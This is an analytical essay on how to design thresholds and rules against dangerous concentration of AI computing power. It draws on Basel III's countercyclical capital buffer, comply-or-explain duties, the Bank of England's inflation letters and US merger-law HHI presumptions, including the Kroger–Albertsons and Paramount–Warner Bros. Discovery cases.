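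The deterrent to overriding the rule must also stay strong. If it is public embarrassment, it weakens as the developer gains influence over what the public reads. A developer that expects the legislature to give way can also weaken the deterrent by signing up hospitals and government departments as customers, because a freeze would then hurt more people and legislators would have more reason to stop it.

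Removing the override protects against this only if the developer cannot get the statute repealed or the monitor's figure revised.

### Rules for rare events

A different line of argument concerns the cost of writing a rule. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes them by when lawmakers settle the content of the law. A rule settles it in advance, as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour does. A standard forbids driving at an "excessive speed" and leaves a court to decide later what that means. Rules cost more to write, while standards cost more each time someone has to predict or apply them. A rule therefore pays if

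number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

A binding rule saves more effort when cases are frequent, and the most when they are also alike, because one formula then fits most of them. Merger control meets both conditions fairly well, since competition authorities review many mergers and ask similar questions about each. Attempts to seize power meet neither condition, since they are rare and one might depend on chips while the next depends on control of a security service. Court decisions gradually turn a standard into something closer to a rule, but rare events produce few decisions.

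This is a good argument against defining every kind of AI-enabled coup in a statute, but a weaker one against a threshold for computing power, which applies to every large purchase of chips by a leading developer. Developers make such purchases often, and with a numerical threshold they know in advance which ones are allowed. A legislature could reasonably use a rule for chip purchases and a standard for AI-enabled coups.

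The stakes matter as well as the number of cases. Suppose that missing a real danger counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, because a successful seizure of power would be close to irreversible, and the rest of the worked example stays the same. The automatic trigger now beats the reluctant official when danger is real in more than about 2% of crossings. When danger is real in more than about 7%, it also beats the trigger with an override, since missing even one real danger in ten now causes a large loss. The reluctant official is the best of the three only if danger is real in fewer than about 0.5% of crossings.

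High stakes therefore favour automatic responses even when most alarms are false, but only if a false alarm does little harm. A freeze that gave officials lasting control over a leading developer could itself concentrate power, and a value of 10 for the harm of acting needlessly would then be far too low.

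## Guided discretion and the duty to comply or explain

Bank regulators have tried to combine a formula with official judgment. Under *guided discretion*, a published formula gives a starting value, and officials may depart from it after weighing other evidence. The best-documented example is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up during credit booms and can use in downturns. Dozens of countries have adopted it since 2013, so researchers can compare the formula's values with those officials chose.

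### How the buffer works

When a credit boom ends, losses reduce banks' capital. Banks close to the regulatory minimum then cut their lending to stay above it, which makes the downturn worse. The countercyclical buffer requires banks to hold more capital during the boom, so that regulators can lower the requirement when banks come under stress and banks can keep lending. It is part of Basel III, the international bank standards that the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, set after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) treats any slowing of the boom as a side benefit.

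The buffer normally lies between zero and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a 1.25% buffer needs €1.25 billion of capital on top of its other requirements. Banks get up to twelve months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. Officials have discretion over the size of the buffer, but limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses apply automatically to a bank that falls short of it.

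### From credit to a suggested buffer

The formula starts from the ratio of credit to GDP. Credit here means all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, including bonds and loans from abroad, so lending that moves outside the banks still counts. The *credit-to-GDP gap* is the distance between this ratio and its long-term trend:

gap = credit-to-GDP ratio − trend

A standard statistical tool, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, supplies the trend. It picks the line that minimises

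sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

The first part penalises gaps between the trend and the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. If the smoothing parameter λ is zero, the trend equals the data, and as λ grows the trend approaches a straight line. Economists typically set λ to 1,600 for ordinary business cycles in quarterly data. The Basel Committee chose 400,000 because credit cycles last much longer. The filter is also one-sided, so the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter, as an official at the time would have had to do.

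Lof and Jylhä (2019), in *Mind the Basel Gap*, show that the credit-to-GDP gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over the previous sixteen quarters. The gap therefore roughly measures how much faster credit has grown than the economy over four years.

The last step turns the gap, in percentage points, into a suggested buffer, called the *buffer guide*:

- gap below 2: buffer = 0
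- gap from 2 to 10: buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8
- gap above 10: buffer = 2.5%

Suppose credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%. The gap is 6 percentage points, halfway between the thresholds of 2 and 10, so the guide is 2.5% × 4/8 = 1.25%. The Committee chose these thresholds because they fitted past banking crises reasonably well.

### Why the formula is only a starting point

The Committee considered a strict rule and rejected it. It reasoned in 2009 that such a rule would require great confidence that the indicator never sends false signals, and that "this level of confidence will not be possible" (quoted in Repullo and Saurina, 2011, *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*).

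A fall in GDP can produce a false signal by raising the ratio of credit to GDP. If GDP falls from 100 to 96 while credit stays at 150, the ratio rises from 150% to about 156% although nobody has borrowed more. Against a trend of 150%, the guide rises from zero to about 1.3%, and a mechanical rule would require banks to hold more capital during a recession. Germany has adjusted its own version of the gap so that a fall in GDP cannot raise it.

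The trend also causes problems. In *Shelter from the storm*, an article for the European Central Bank (ECB), Babić and Fahr (2019) explain that a long boom pulls the trend up, which makes the gap look too small. After the bust, the trend stays high for years and the gap turns heavily negative. The next boom then starts from far below the trend, so the guide stays at zero until the boom is well advanced. The gap is also revised later, and Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) argue in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* that the figure officials see at the time is unreliable.

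The guidance therefore expects every authority to calculate and disclose the guide and to explain how it weighed the evidence, but the guide "does not need to play a dominant role". Officials should also look at asset prices, banks' funding costs, surveys of lending conditions and borrowers' ability to repay. Judgment matters most in deciding when to release the buffer, because credit often keeps rising after trouble has started. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found that the gap was the best indicator for building the buffer up, while others, such as credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay), were better for releasing it.

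### Does the gap point the wrong way?

Repullo and Saurina think the Committee chose the wrong indicator. They compared the gap with GDP growth in seven large economies from 1986 to 2009 and found that the gap tended to be high when growth was low. The correlation was negative in six of the economies and averaged −0.21 across all seven. In Britain, where it was −0.58, the gap stood at almost 30 points in 2009, so the formula would have set the buffer at the full 2.5% during a severe recession. The results depend on how credit is measured. With another measure, the American correlation changes from positive to negative, the German one changes from negative to slightly positive, and the average falls to about −0.36.

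They doubted that supervisors would handle the release well. A supervisor who worries about individual banks failing will be reluctant to lower capital requirements in a downturn, and markets may take a release as a sign that things are worse than they thought. They predicted that even a supervisor concerned with the whole economy "would probably do too little too late". So they wanted a stricter rule with a better indicator, such as credit growth, which had an average correlation of about 0.5 with GDP growth. Their preferred proposal was to multiply banks' minimum capital requirements by a factor that rises and falls with GDP growth, with no supervisor involved.

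Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, reply that this criticism concerns the wrong cycle. The buffer protects banks against the financial cycle, in which credit and property prices rise and fall over much longer periods than GDP does, so its indicator should warn of banking crises. In their comparison of six indicators across 26 countries from 1980 to 2012, the gap was the best single indicator of crises two to five years ahead. The debt service ratio, the share of income that goes on interest and repayments, did better at shorter horizons. A two-year warning is useful because banks need up to a year's notice of a buffer increase.

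Drehmann and Tsatsaronis also dispute the correlation. They found that it was only −0.08 across 53 countries from 1980 to 2013, and that it vanished when they excluded quarters during and just after crises and quarters when the gap was too low to call for a buffer. Excluding the crisis quarters makes sense if officials release the buffer as soon as a crisis starts, but Repullo and Saurina doubted that they would. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis argue more convincingly that a badly timed buffer would hurt the economy only moderately, citing estimates that an extra percentage point of required capital lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

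Neither side wants to tie the buffer mechanically to the gap. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reject this because no indicator is infallible and several together predict better than one. The two sides disagree about whether officials can be trusted to act promptly in a crisis.

### What authorities did with the guide

In 2018 five euro-area countries announced higher buffers. The figures in this table come from Babić and Fahr.

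| Country | Buffer suggested by the guide | Buffer announced |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Ireland | 0 | 1% |
| Lithuania | 0 | 1% |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 0.25% |
| Slovakia | 0.75% | 1.5% |

None of the five matched the guide, and four went above it. Ireland's central bank, for instance, acted while the country's gap was deeply negative, because past credit cycles there had been unusually severe and it wanted the capital in place early.

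Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) found much the same in *The countercyclical capital buffer*, a wider survey of 33 advanced economies for Norway's central bank. Seven of them, including Britain, Denmark and Ireland, had set positive buffers despite large negative gaps, while six, including France, Germany and Sweden, had set buffers below the guide. Only a few decisions matched the guide, mostly early in the build-up of a buffer, and even then the authorities gave other reasons more weight.

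Some countries built their own guides. Hong Kong calculates one figure from credit and property prices and another from signs of stress in the banking system, then takes the lower one, so stress can lower the suggested buffer even while credit is still high. In Hungary, officials must check four conditions before a gradual reduction, including that credit growth has fallen for three quarters in a row. This restricts them only when they lower the buffer, which suits a regulator who fears relaxing it too early.

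Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, published by the Austrian National Bank, tested whether actual buffers followed the buffer guide in 29 European countries from 2015 to 2023. If authorities had followed the guide, actual buffers would have been about one point higher for each additional point in the guide. The estimated difference was −0.03 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other indicators that European guidance recommends did not explain the authorities' decisions either.

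This result is weaker evidence about officials than it seems, because an authority that followed the formula exactly would usually have done nothing in the years sampled. The median gap in the sample was about −17 points, and the guide was zero in at least three-quarters of the observations.

### The releases of March 2020

The pandemic was the first time many countries lowered the buffer together. By the end of 2019, 15 of the 33 countries in Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer's survey had announced a positive buffer. Almost all of them cut it when the pandemic struck, typically to zero, though Luxembourg had not done so by the time of the survey. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hong Kong, Norway and Slovakia, which had higher buffers than most, kept part of theirs. The Czech authorities cited restrictions on dividends to justify their partial cut, and Slovakia waited to cut its buffer until its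 main banks had decided whether to pay dividends.

Repullo and Saurina's prediction of "too little too late" was therefore wrong, at least on timing. But this was a fairly easy test, because the shock was obvious and banks were unlikely to object to a lower requirement. A slow credit bust would be harder, because officials would first have to agree that it had begun.

Another weakness was that most countries that cut their buffers to zero had little to cut. Prompt release is of little use if the authorities were late in building the buffer up. In the extreme case, Germany announced a buffer of 0.25% in 2019 and withdrew it in March 2020, before the notice period had ended, so German banks never had to hold it.

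### A buffer for normal times

Several authorities have responded by setting a positive buffer in normal times, when risks are neither high nor low, instead of waiting for signs of a boom. They raise or lower the buffer from there. Britain introduced this approach with a normal level of about 1% and doubled that level to about 2% in December 2019. Lithuania chose 1% because its banks' losses in past downturns had averaged about 1% of risk-weighted assets. The United States, by contrast, explicitly treats zero as the normal setting.

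A normal-times buffer is available for shocks unrelated to credit, such as a pandemic. It also reduces the harm from recognising a boom late, and officials can increase it in smaller steps. Döme and Sigmund add that banks hesitate to dip into capital they are still required to hold because they fear how supervisors and markets will react, whereas an announced release makes clear that they may use it.

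Döme and Sigmund counted nine of their 29 countries as having adopted the approach by the end of 2023. The count is generous, because Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer had described three of the nine (Denmark, Ireland and Norway) as merely activating the buffer early, after explicitly judging that risks might be building. Other countries have since adopted the approach, including Spain, which announced a buffer of 0.5% from October 2025, and Portugal, which announced one of 0.75% from January 2026.

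Döme and Sigmund estimate that countries that promise a positive buffer in normal times set buffers about one percentage point higher than other countries. This is close to true by definition, but it shows how much the default matters. When the formula gives zero, an official who wants a buffer has to argue for it against the banks, whereas when the normal level is 1% or 2%, whoever wants a lower buffer has to make the case.

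### Good judgment or a bias to inaction?

Babić and Fahr mention that buffers below the guide might reflect an "inaction bias". An official has a reason to put off an increase because banks and borrowers bear the burden now, while the benefit comes in a crisis that may be years away, when she may no longer be in office.

In the Norwegian survey, seven countries imposed buffers even though the guide stood at zero, which officials could have used as an excuse to impose none. The record therefore does not show officials using their discretion simply to spare banks. They also had good reason to distrust the gap.

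Still, 18 of the 33 countries had never announced a positive buffer by the time the pandemic began, and many of the others had only small ones. Döme and Sigmund also find that buffers were about 0.4 points higher in countries where banks do not help to pay for their own supervision. This could be a sign of capture, but the estimate is only weakly significant and just seven countries are in that group. The evidence suggests slowness more than favouritism. In particular, a number of authorities adopted a positive buffer as their normal level, so they evidently did not expect to spot the next boom, or to win the argument about it, in time.

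Döme and Sigmund also calculate that, if the formula had been binding before the crisis of 2007–2008, banks in the European Union would have needed about €287 billion of additional capital by the end of 2006. Governments later spent roughly €240 billion on supporting financial institutions. The €287 billion is an upper bound, because it assumes that banks would not have met the requirement out of capital they already held. It is also a total for the whole Union, and spare capital in a sound French bank would not have helped a failing Irish one. But most of the countries that the formula would have flagged went on to have a crisis. An authority bound to the formula would therefore have done better before the crisis but worse afterwards, since a decade after 2006 the formula gave almost no signal, partly because the earlier boom had distorted its trend.

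### Comply or explain

Under guided discretion, officials are free to decide but are expected to account for their decisions. A comply-or-explain duty makes that account mandatory. The idea became well known through British company law. In 1992 a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, set up after a series of corporate scandals, published a code of good practice for company boards. Companies did not have to follow the code, but the London Stock Exchange required listed companies to say whether they had and to give reasons where they had not. Under the code's present-day successor, a company whose chief executive also chairs the board has to explain why.

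The reasoning is similar to the Basel Committee's. One set of rules will not suit every company, just as one formula will not suit every banking system, so a company with a good reason to depart from the rules should be able to do so and explain why. Shareholders then judge the explanation and can sell their shares or vote against the directors if they find it poor.

European bank regulation places a comparable duty on public authorities. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body responsible for risks to the financial system as a whole, issues non-binding recommendations, but an authority that does not act on one must justify its inaction. The ESRB's 2014 recommendation on the buffer repeated the Basel formula and the principle of guided discretion. EU law also requires an authority to publish the guide alongside the buffer it has chosen and to justify its choice.

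Britain applies the idea to monetary policy. When inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its target, currently 2%, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister. The governor must explain why inflation has missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it and when it expects inflation to return to target. If inflation stays that far from the target, the governor writes again.

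The duty to write leaves interest rate decisions to the Bank. Inflation reached 5.2% in September 2011, and the governor, Mervyn King, wrote a series of letters attributing most of the rise to the temporary effects of a higher sales tax and of energy and import prices. The Bank kept its interest rate at 0.5%, and a year later inflation had fallen to 2.2%. A rule that forced the Bank to raise rates whenever inflation passed 3% would have tightened policy unnecessarily in a weak economy. The drawback is that the duty is almost the same for a large miss as for a small one. When inflation was 11.1% in October 2022, the governor had to write the Chancellor the same kind of letter as he would have at 3.1%.

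### How good are the explanations?

Many explanations contain little information. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 non-financial British companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance with the code increased over that period, but companies that did not comply often used standard phrases that could have come from any company. The duty thus did more to spread the recommended practices than to improve the explanations.

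The Financial Reporting Council, which now maintains the British code, still criticised weak explanations in its 2021 advice on the subject. In its view, a good explanation describes the company's circumstances, gives a convincing reason for the departure from the code, addresses any risks the departure creates, and, if the departure is temporary, specifies when the company intends to comply.

Bank regulators' explanations have a similar weakness. In all six cases where Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer found buffers below the guide, the authorities stressed additional indicators and their own judgment. They may well have relied on these, but an authority that only wanted to avoid a quarrel with its banks could have given the same explanation. Communication also varied widely across the 33 countries. Those that had used the buffer most tended to explain their decisions most, so outsiders learned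 least from the authorities that did nothing, where an inaction bias would be found.

### When an explanation constrains anyone

In the concentration game, the official tolerates a firm that has crossed the threshold because freezing it would add 1 to her losses. A duty to explain changes her decision only if giving a poor explanation adds more than 1 to her losses. A good explanation should add much less. If critics attack good and bad explanations equally, the duty penalizes every departure by the same amount and discourages justified ones too. If nobody reacts to either, she can publish a paragraph of standard phrases and keep tolerating the firm.

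Critics need a meaningful public benchmark to tell good explanations from bad ones. Inflation of 5.2% against a target of 2% clearly needs explaining. But an authority that sets a buffer of zero when the guide is also zero has complied, so it has nothing to explain, even if a boom is under way. Between 2015 and 2023, authorities that did nothing therefore didn't have to explain themselves under the guide, while Ireland and Lithuania had to justify acting. If the normal level is 1% or 2%, an authority with no buffer has to explain why.

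The explanation also needs a named author. The governor signs the letter to the Chancellor, and newspapers report it as the governor's failure or excuse. Responsibility for the buffer is harder to assign. In Denmark, for example, a council prepares the decision and a minister makes it, so each can blame the other unless the law specifies who must give the reasons.

Finally, someone must be able to impose consequences for a bad explanation. Shareholders can vote directors out, although an investor with a tiny stake has little reason to read the governance report. The Chancellor cannot normally overrule the Bank on interest rates, so the pressure on a governor comes mostly from Parliament, the press and investors who may stop believing in the target. The euro area has a stronger arrangement for the buffer. National authorities notify the ECB of their decisions, and it can impose a higher buffer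 but not a lower one, so an authority that explains away a boom risks being overruled.

The governor's letter has to say when inflation should return to target so that even a powerful audience has something to check. A regulator who declines to freeze the developer at 41% could make a similar commitment, for example by saying that the rise comes from a rental contract that ends in the spring. Anyone could then check in the summer report whether the share has fallen. If she said only that she had considered all relevant factors, no later figure could prove her wrong.

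## Concentration thresholds in merger law as rebuttable presumptions

American merger law uses a rebuttable presumption, which is stricter than comply or explain. Since 1963, courts have presumed a merger unlawful if it would raise concentration past a threshold, so there is a long record of how a threshold works when both sides can afford good lawyers.

### The index and its arithmetic

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

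HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. With shares in per cent, it runs from nearly zero, when there are only tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with a 40% share adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

If two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, they contribute (a + b)² instead of a² + b², so the index rises by 2ab.

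In a market with shares of 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%, the HHI is 900 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 225 = 2,150. If a firm with 20% merges with one with 15%, the index rises by 2 × 20 × 15 = 600, to 2,750. This assumes that the merged firm keeps all of both firms' customers, but it may lose some if it raises prices.

### How the thresholds changed

The US Department of Justice first published merger guidelines in 1968 and has issued them jointly with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since 1992. The guidelines tell companies which mergers these two federal antitrust agencies are likely to challenge. *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers* (Nocke and Whinston, 2022) traces the guidelines' concentration thresholds up to 2010, and the Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines* gives the current ones.

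| Guidelines | Mergers that the agencies treated as probably harmful |
|---|---|
| 1968 | Depended on the two firms' shares, for example 5% buying 5% |
| 1982 | HHI above 1,800 and a rise of more than 100 |
| 2010 | HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 |
| 2023 | HHI above 1,800 and a rise of more than 100, or a merged share above 30% and a rise of more than 100 |

The 1968 rules were stricter still in concentrated markets. Where the four largest firms together had more than 75% of the market, a firm with a 4% share could not buy another with 4%. In 1982 the department became much more lenient. A merger of two firms with 5% each, which raises the HHI by only 50, went from presumptively illegal to presumptively legal.

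The second test of 2023 covers large firms in otherwise fragmented markets. If a firm with 28% of the market buys one with 3% and all the others are tiny, the HHI after the merger is only about 1,000, which does not trigger the first test. The merger does trigger the second test, because the merged firm has 31% of the market and the HHI has risen by 168.

According to Nocke and Whinston, the agencies never clearly explained the economic basis for the thresholds of 1968 or 1982. In 2010 the agencies changed the thresholds, saying they wanted them to match the mergers they were actually challenging. This made the guidelines a more accurate forecast of enforcement, but a threshold that officials adjust to match their own practice does little to restrain them. In 2023 the agencies returned to the 1982 figures, saying these better reflected the law and the risk of harm.

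### From presumption to rebuttal

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main federal merger statute, forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" but sets no numerical threshold. The Supreme Court applied a market-share test in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), in which the government sued to stop two of Philadelphia's largest banks from forming a bank with at least 30% of the local market. The Court held that a merger that produces a firm with an undue share and significantly increases concentration is "so inherently likely to lessen competition substantially that it must be enjoined", unless there is evidence to the contrary. It did not specify the smallest share that would be undue, but said that 30% was clearly enough. The justices wanted to spare trial judges a sprawling economic inquiry and to let businesses predict which mergers were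 lawful.

In *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington set out the steps that judges still follow:

1. The government shows that the merger would lead to undue concentration, which creates the presumption.
2. The companies produce evidence that the figures give a misleading picture of the merger's likely effect.
3. If they do, the government has to produce further evidence of harm. It also bears the burden of persuading the judge throughout.

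The case concerned underground drilling rigs. The merger raised the HHI from 2,878 to 4,303, far above any threshold, but the government still lost. The buyers were sophisticated and bought so few rigs that a handful of contracts could change the market shares, and the court thought new manufacturers could enter the market.

The third step weakens this presumption. Crossing the threshold obliges the companies to produce evidence, but the government still loses if the judge is undecided at the end. Someone drafting a presumption for the developer at 41% would have to choose between this rule and a stricter one, in which the developer must also persuade the judge and a freeze follows if the judge is undecided.

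In 2024 the FTC sued to stop Kroger, a supermarket chain, from buying its rival Albertsons for $24.6 billion. The FTC defined the market as supermarkets and supercentres such as Walmart in each local area, leaving out warehouse clubs such as Costco, and calculated that the merger exceeded the thresholds in the 2023 Merger Guidelines in many of these areas. The companies' economist called these thresholds "unreasonably low" and used the 2010 thresholds instead. The judge saw no reason to prefer an earlier edition of the guidelines (Wohlleben and Bernardini, 2025, *The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines*).

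Kroger and Albertsons tried to rebut the presumption by offering to sell 579 stores to a grocery wholesaler, which would run them as a competitor, and by promising that Kroger would spend $1 billion on lowering prices. The judge doubted that the wholesaler could run so many supermarkets successfully, and nobody could have enforced the promise on prices. She blocked the merger in December 2024, and Albertsons abandoned it the next day.

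Merging companies sometimes rebut the presumption. In 2020 a judge allowed the mobile network T-Mobile to buy its rival Sprint, even though the several states trying to stop the merger had established the presumption. He did so partly because he found that Sprint was too weak to compete strongly alone, and partly because the satellite company Dish had agreed to build a new network. In 2025 Dish's parent company agreed to sell much of its spectrum and gave up on running a full network of its own. Rebuttal evidence is often a prediction, and by the time it proves wrong the merger is hard to undo. A developer's evidence that its customers could easily move to a rival would have the same weakness.

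Still, the presumption usually decides the case. Nocke and Whinston quote two antitrust economists, Carl Shapiro and Howard Shelanski, who say the government wins almost every case in which it establishes the presumption. This win rate is partly due to selection, since the agencies choose which mergers to challenge and drop the weak cases.

Two other features affect how well the design would transfer to AI. First, the evidence needed to rebut the presumption increases with concentration, so a merger that takes the HHI to 1,810 is much easier to defend than one that takes it to 5,000. A freeze at 40% has no such gradation. Second, companies must notify the agencies of large mergers and wait before completing them, so officials can act before the deal becomes hard to reverse, much like the official who decides on permission in the concentration game. But the presumption applies only to mergers,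 so it would not cover a developer that goes from 28% to 41% by buying chips.

### Does the index predict harm?

A presumption based on concentration is only as reliable as the link between the concentration measure and harm. Nocke and Whinston examine one kind of harm, in which the merged firm raises prices without cooperation from rivals. They find that the change in the HHI predicts this harm, but the level does not.

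The simplest of their models shows why. Firms sell an identical product and choose how much to produce. A firm that produces less pushes up the price of everything it still sells, so a firm that has doubled in size by merging gains twice as much from a given price rise. Only lower costs can offset this. If the two merging firms each have a share *s* (as a fraction), then to keep prices from rising the merger has to cut their cost per unit by

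s / (ε − s)

where ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises. With ε = 1.5 and shares of 10% each, the saving has to be 0.1/1.4, or about 7%.

The formula does not include rivals' shares, so the saving needed to protect customers is 7% whether these two firms face a single rival with 80% of the market or eight rivals with 10% each. The merger raises the HHI by 200 in either case, to 6,800 with one rival and 1,200 with eight. Under the 2023 tests, only the merger in the market with one rival is presumed unlawful.

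Nocke and Whinston then simulated mergers between American brewers in local beer markets. Each additional 100 points of change in the HHI raised the required saving by two to three percentage points, while an additional 100 points in the level raised it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If mergers typically save 3%, they begin to harm customers when the change exceeds a figure between 150 and 200 points. A simple threshold on the change alone protected customers nearly as well as the best possible policy. The 1982 and 2010 thresholds did not benefit customers unless savings reached 5%.

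The level of concentration may still matter in other ways. A proof in the paper's appendix shows that if the savings fall slightly short, customers lose more when the remaining rivals are very unequal in size. A high level might also make it easier for the remaining firms to keep prices up together, and economic research on collusion was one reason the department adopted the HHI in 1982. For AI power concentration the level matters most, because a developer with 80% of computing power has the same power over others whether it got there by merging or by growing.

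The agencies have treated both numbers as informative. Nocke and Whinston's *Online Appendix* reproduces FTC figures on 1,359 mergers between 1996 and 2011 that received a "second request", a demand for much more information. The table shows a selection of these figures, giving the number of mergers in each group and the percentage that the FTC tried to block or modify.

| HHI after the merger | Rise of 100–199 | Rise of 300–499 | Rise of 500–799 |
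|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,800 | 35% of 48 | 61% of 28 | 30% of 10 |
| 2,000–2,399 | 14% of 7 | 57% of 44 | 73% of 44 |
| 2,400–2,999 | 67% of 6 | 75% of 24 | 76% of 58 |
| 5,000–6,999 | 100% of 6 | 89% of 9 | 100% of 19 |

Over the whole period, about 1,200 of the mergers exceeded both thresholds, an HHI of 1,800 after the merger and an increase of 100. The FTC acted against 83% of them and let the other 17% through without conditions. It also acted against 40% of the mergers that left the HHI below 1,800. So the threshold was neither a prohibition nor a safe harbour. These rates would be much lower for mergers in general, because the agencies send second requests only when they already have doubts.

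Wohlleben and Bernardini, economists at two consultancies, tested the 2023 thresholds on simulated data. They created 30,000 markets with four to nine firms each, merged two random firms in each market, and allowed cost savings of up to 5%. They counted a merger as a false positive if the thresholds flagged it but the merger lowered prices, and as a false negative if the thresholds missed it but the merger raised prices by at least 2%.

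| Test | False positives | False negatives | Share of all mergers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 thresholds | 14.5% | 2.7% | 38.5% |
| 2023 thresholds | 53.1% | 0.03% | 77.7% |
| Rise above 200 only | 32.8% | 0% | 58.2% |

By this measure, the 2023 thresholds do worse on both counts than a test that ignores the level of concentration. This supports Nocke and Whinston less than it seems to, because the simulation uses a standard model of price competition in which they had already shown that rivals' shares do not affect the cost saving needed.

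The two papers seem to disagree about how strict the thresholds should be. Nocke and Whinston consider the 2010 thresholds too lax, while Wohlleben and Bernardini criticise the 2023 ones for flagging too many mergers. Much of the disagreement depends on what they count as harm. Nocke and Whinston count any loss to consumers, whereas Wohlleben and Bernardini do not treat a missed price rise of less than 2% as an error. They also grant that a false negative is worse than a false positive, since officials can investigate a flagged merger and then clear it. A 53% false-positive rate may therefore be tolerable for a test that starts an investigation, though it would be too high for one that imposes a freeze.

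### Choosing the market and changing the numbers

Officials and judges keep considerable discretion, beginning with the choice of market in which to measure shares. The change in the HHI depends on the product of the merging firms' shares, so doubling the size of the market cuts it to a quarter. Suppose a judge in the five-firm example adds to the market another product with the same total sales, made by many tiny firms. The merging firms' shares fall from 20% and 15% to 10% and 7.5%, and the merger now raises the HHI by 150 instead of 600. The HHI after the merger drops from 2,750 to about 690, and the presumption no longer applies.

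The agencies use a test to limit this freedom. A group of products counts as a market if a single company controlling all of them would find it profitable to raise prices by a small but significant amount, usually 5%. But many groups can pass, and Nocke and Whinston show that the narrowest may contain only the two merging firms' products, in which case any merger would look like a merger to monopoly. They add that the agencies do not appear to insist on the narrowest market in court.

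The agencies can also rewrite the thresholds, since the guidelines are not law and do not bind judges. In February 2025, Andrew Ferguson, the new chairman of the FTC, told his staff in a memo that the 2023 guidelines would stay, although many people had expected Donald Trump's appointees to abandon them after he returned to office. Wohlleben and Bernardini quote his reasons, that guidelines work best with some stability and that replacing them takes time and money. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still cited them as current in the third quarter of 2026.

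Once judges adopt a threshold, later officials find it harder to abandon. The agencies cannot revise the Supreme Court's 30% threshold. Each ruling that relies on the 2023 tests also gives other plaintiffs a precedent to cite, even if a future administration withdraws the tests.

The European Commission's guidelines of 2004 use the index more cautiously. The Commission is unlikely to object if the HHI after a merger is below 1,000, if it is between 1,000 and 2,000 and has risen by less than 250, or if it is above 2,000 and has risen by less than 150. Above these figures the Commission does not presume harm and has to make its case with other evidence. It therefore uses the index mainly to decide which mergers to leave alone. In 2025 the Commission opened a review of these guidelines, which led to a draft revision in 2026. Among other things, it consulted on how much weight to give market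 shares and concentration.

### Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery

In February 2026 the media company Paramount Skydance agreed to buy its rival Warner Bros. Discovery for about $110 billion. The Justice Department cleared the deal in June. A month later twelve states sued to block it under the same statute, as the Washington Examiner reported in *California leads multistate antitrust lawsuit to block Paramount-Warner Bros. merger* (2026). The federal government thought the merger would increase competition, and the states thought the opposite.

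The State of California's *Complaint* (2026), which the other eleven states joined, claimed the presumption in three markets.

| Market | Rise in HHI | HHI after the merger | Merged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-release cinema films | 359 | 2,074 | over 27% |
| Films expected to be top-grossing | 445 | 2,427 | over 30% |
| Basic cable channels | 321 | 2,007 | over 27% |

All three exceed the 2023 thresholds, but none reaches the 2010 guidelines' threshold of 2,500. Under the 2010 guidelines, the states could have relied only on the Supreme Court's 30% threshold, and only for the top-grossing films. The states cited four rulings to show that courts had accepted the 2023 thresholds, the latest from April 2026 in a case about the broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna.

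The states' choice of measure and market also mattered. The merged company would have 27% of the cable channel market measured by the fees distributors pay, but 34% measured by viewing, above the 30% threshold. The states left streaming services such as Netflix out of the market, arguing that cable distributors could not offer them in place of channels. Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, objected that the lawsuits "imagine a Hollywood that no longer exists", according to TurnTo23's *Paramount–Warner Bros. Discovery judge sets 2027 trial date for antitrust fight*.

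The guidelines did not oblige the Justice Department to sue when the merger exceeded their thresholds. The New Republic's *Judge Hands Trump Ally Massive Blow in Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger* points out that Ellison hosted a dinner in honour of the Trump White House seven weeks before the department closed its investigation, and that the acting attorney general attended. This does not prove that the dinner affected the decision. But a presumption that only one enforcer can invoke is useless if the merging company can influence that enforcer. American law partly avoids this problem by letting states and private parties sue as well.

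In July the judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, halted the merger for two weeks, finding that the states had at least raised "serious questions". Paramount then agreed to wait for a ruling or until June 2027, and she set a trial for March. While it waited, Paramount would owe Warner's shareholders about $7 million a day from the end of September.

The trial never happened because the states announced a settlement on 21 September, which TheWrap describes in *Judge Approves Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger Settlement*. Paramount promised to release at least 30 films a year in cinemas for two years and 32 a year for the next three, to spend $300 million a year on American productions, and to negotiate the two companies' cable channels separately. It must pay $30 million for each missing film and might have to sell some channels if it breaks other commitments. Sara Fischer (2026) reports in *Paramount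 closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance* that the deal closed on 6 October.

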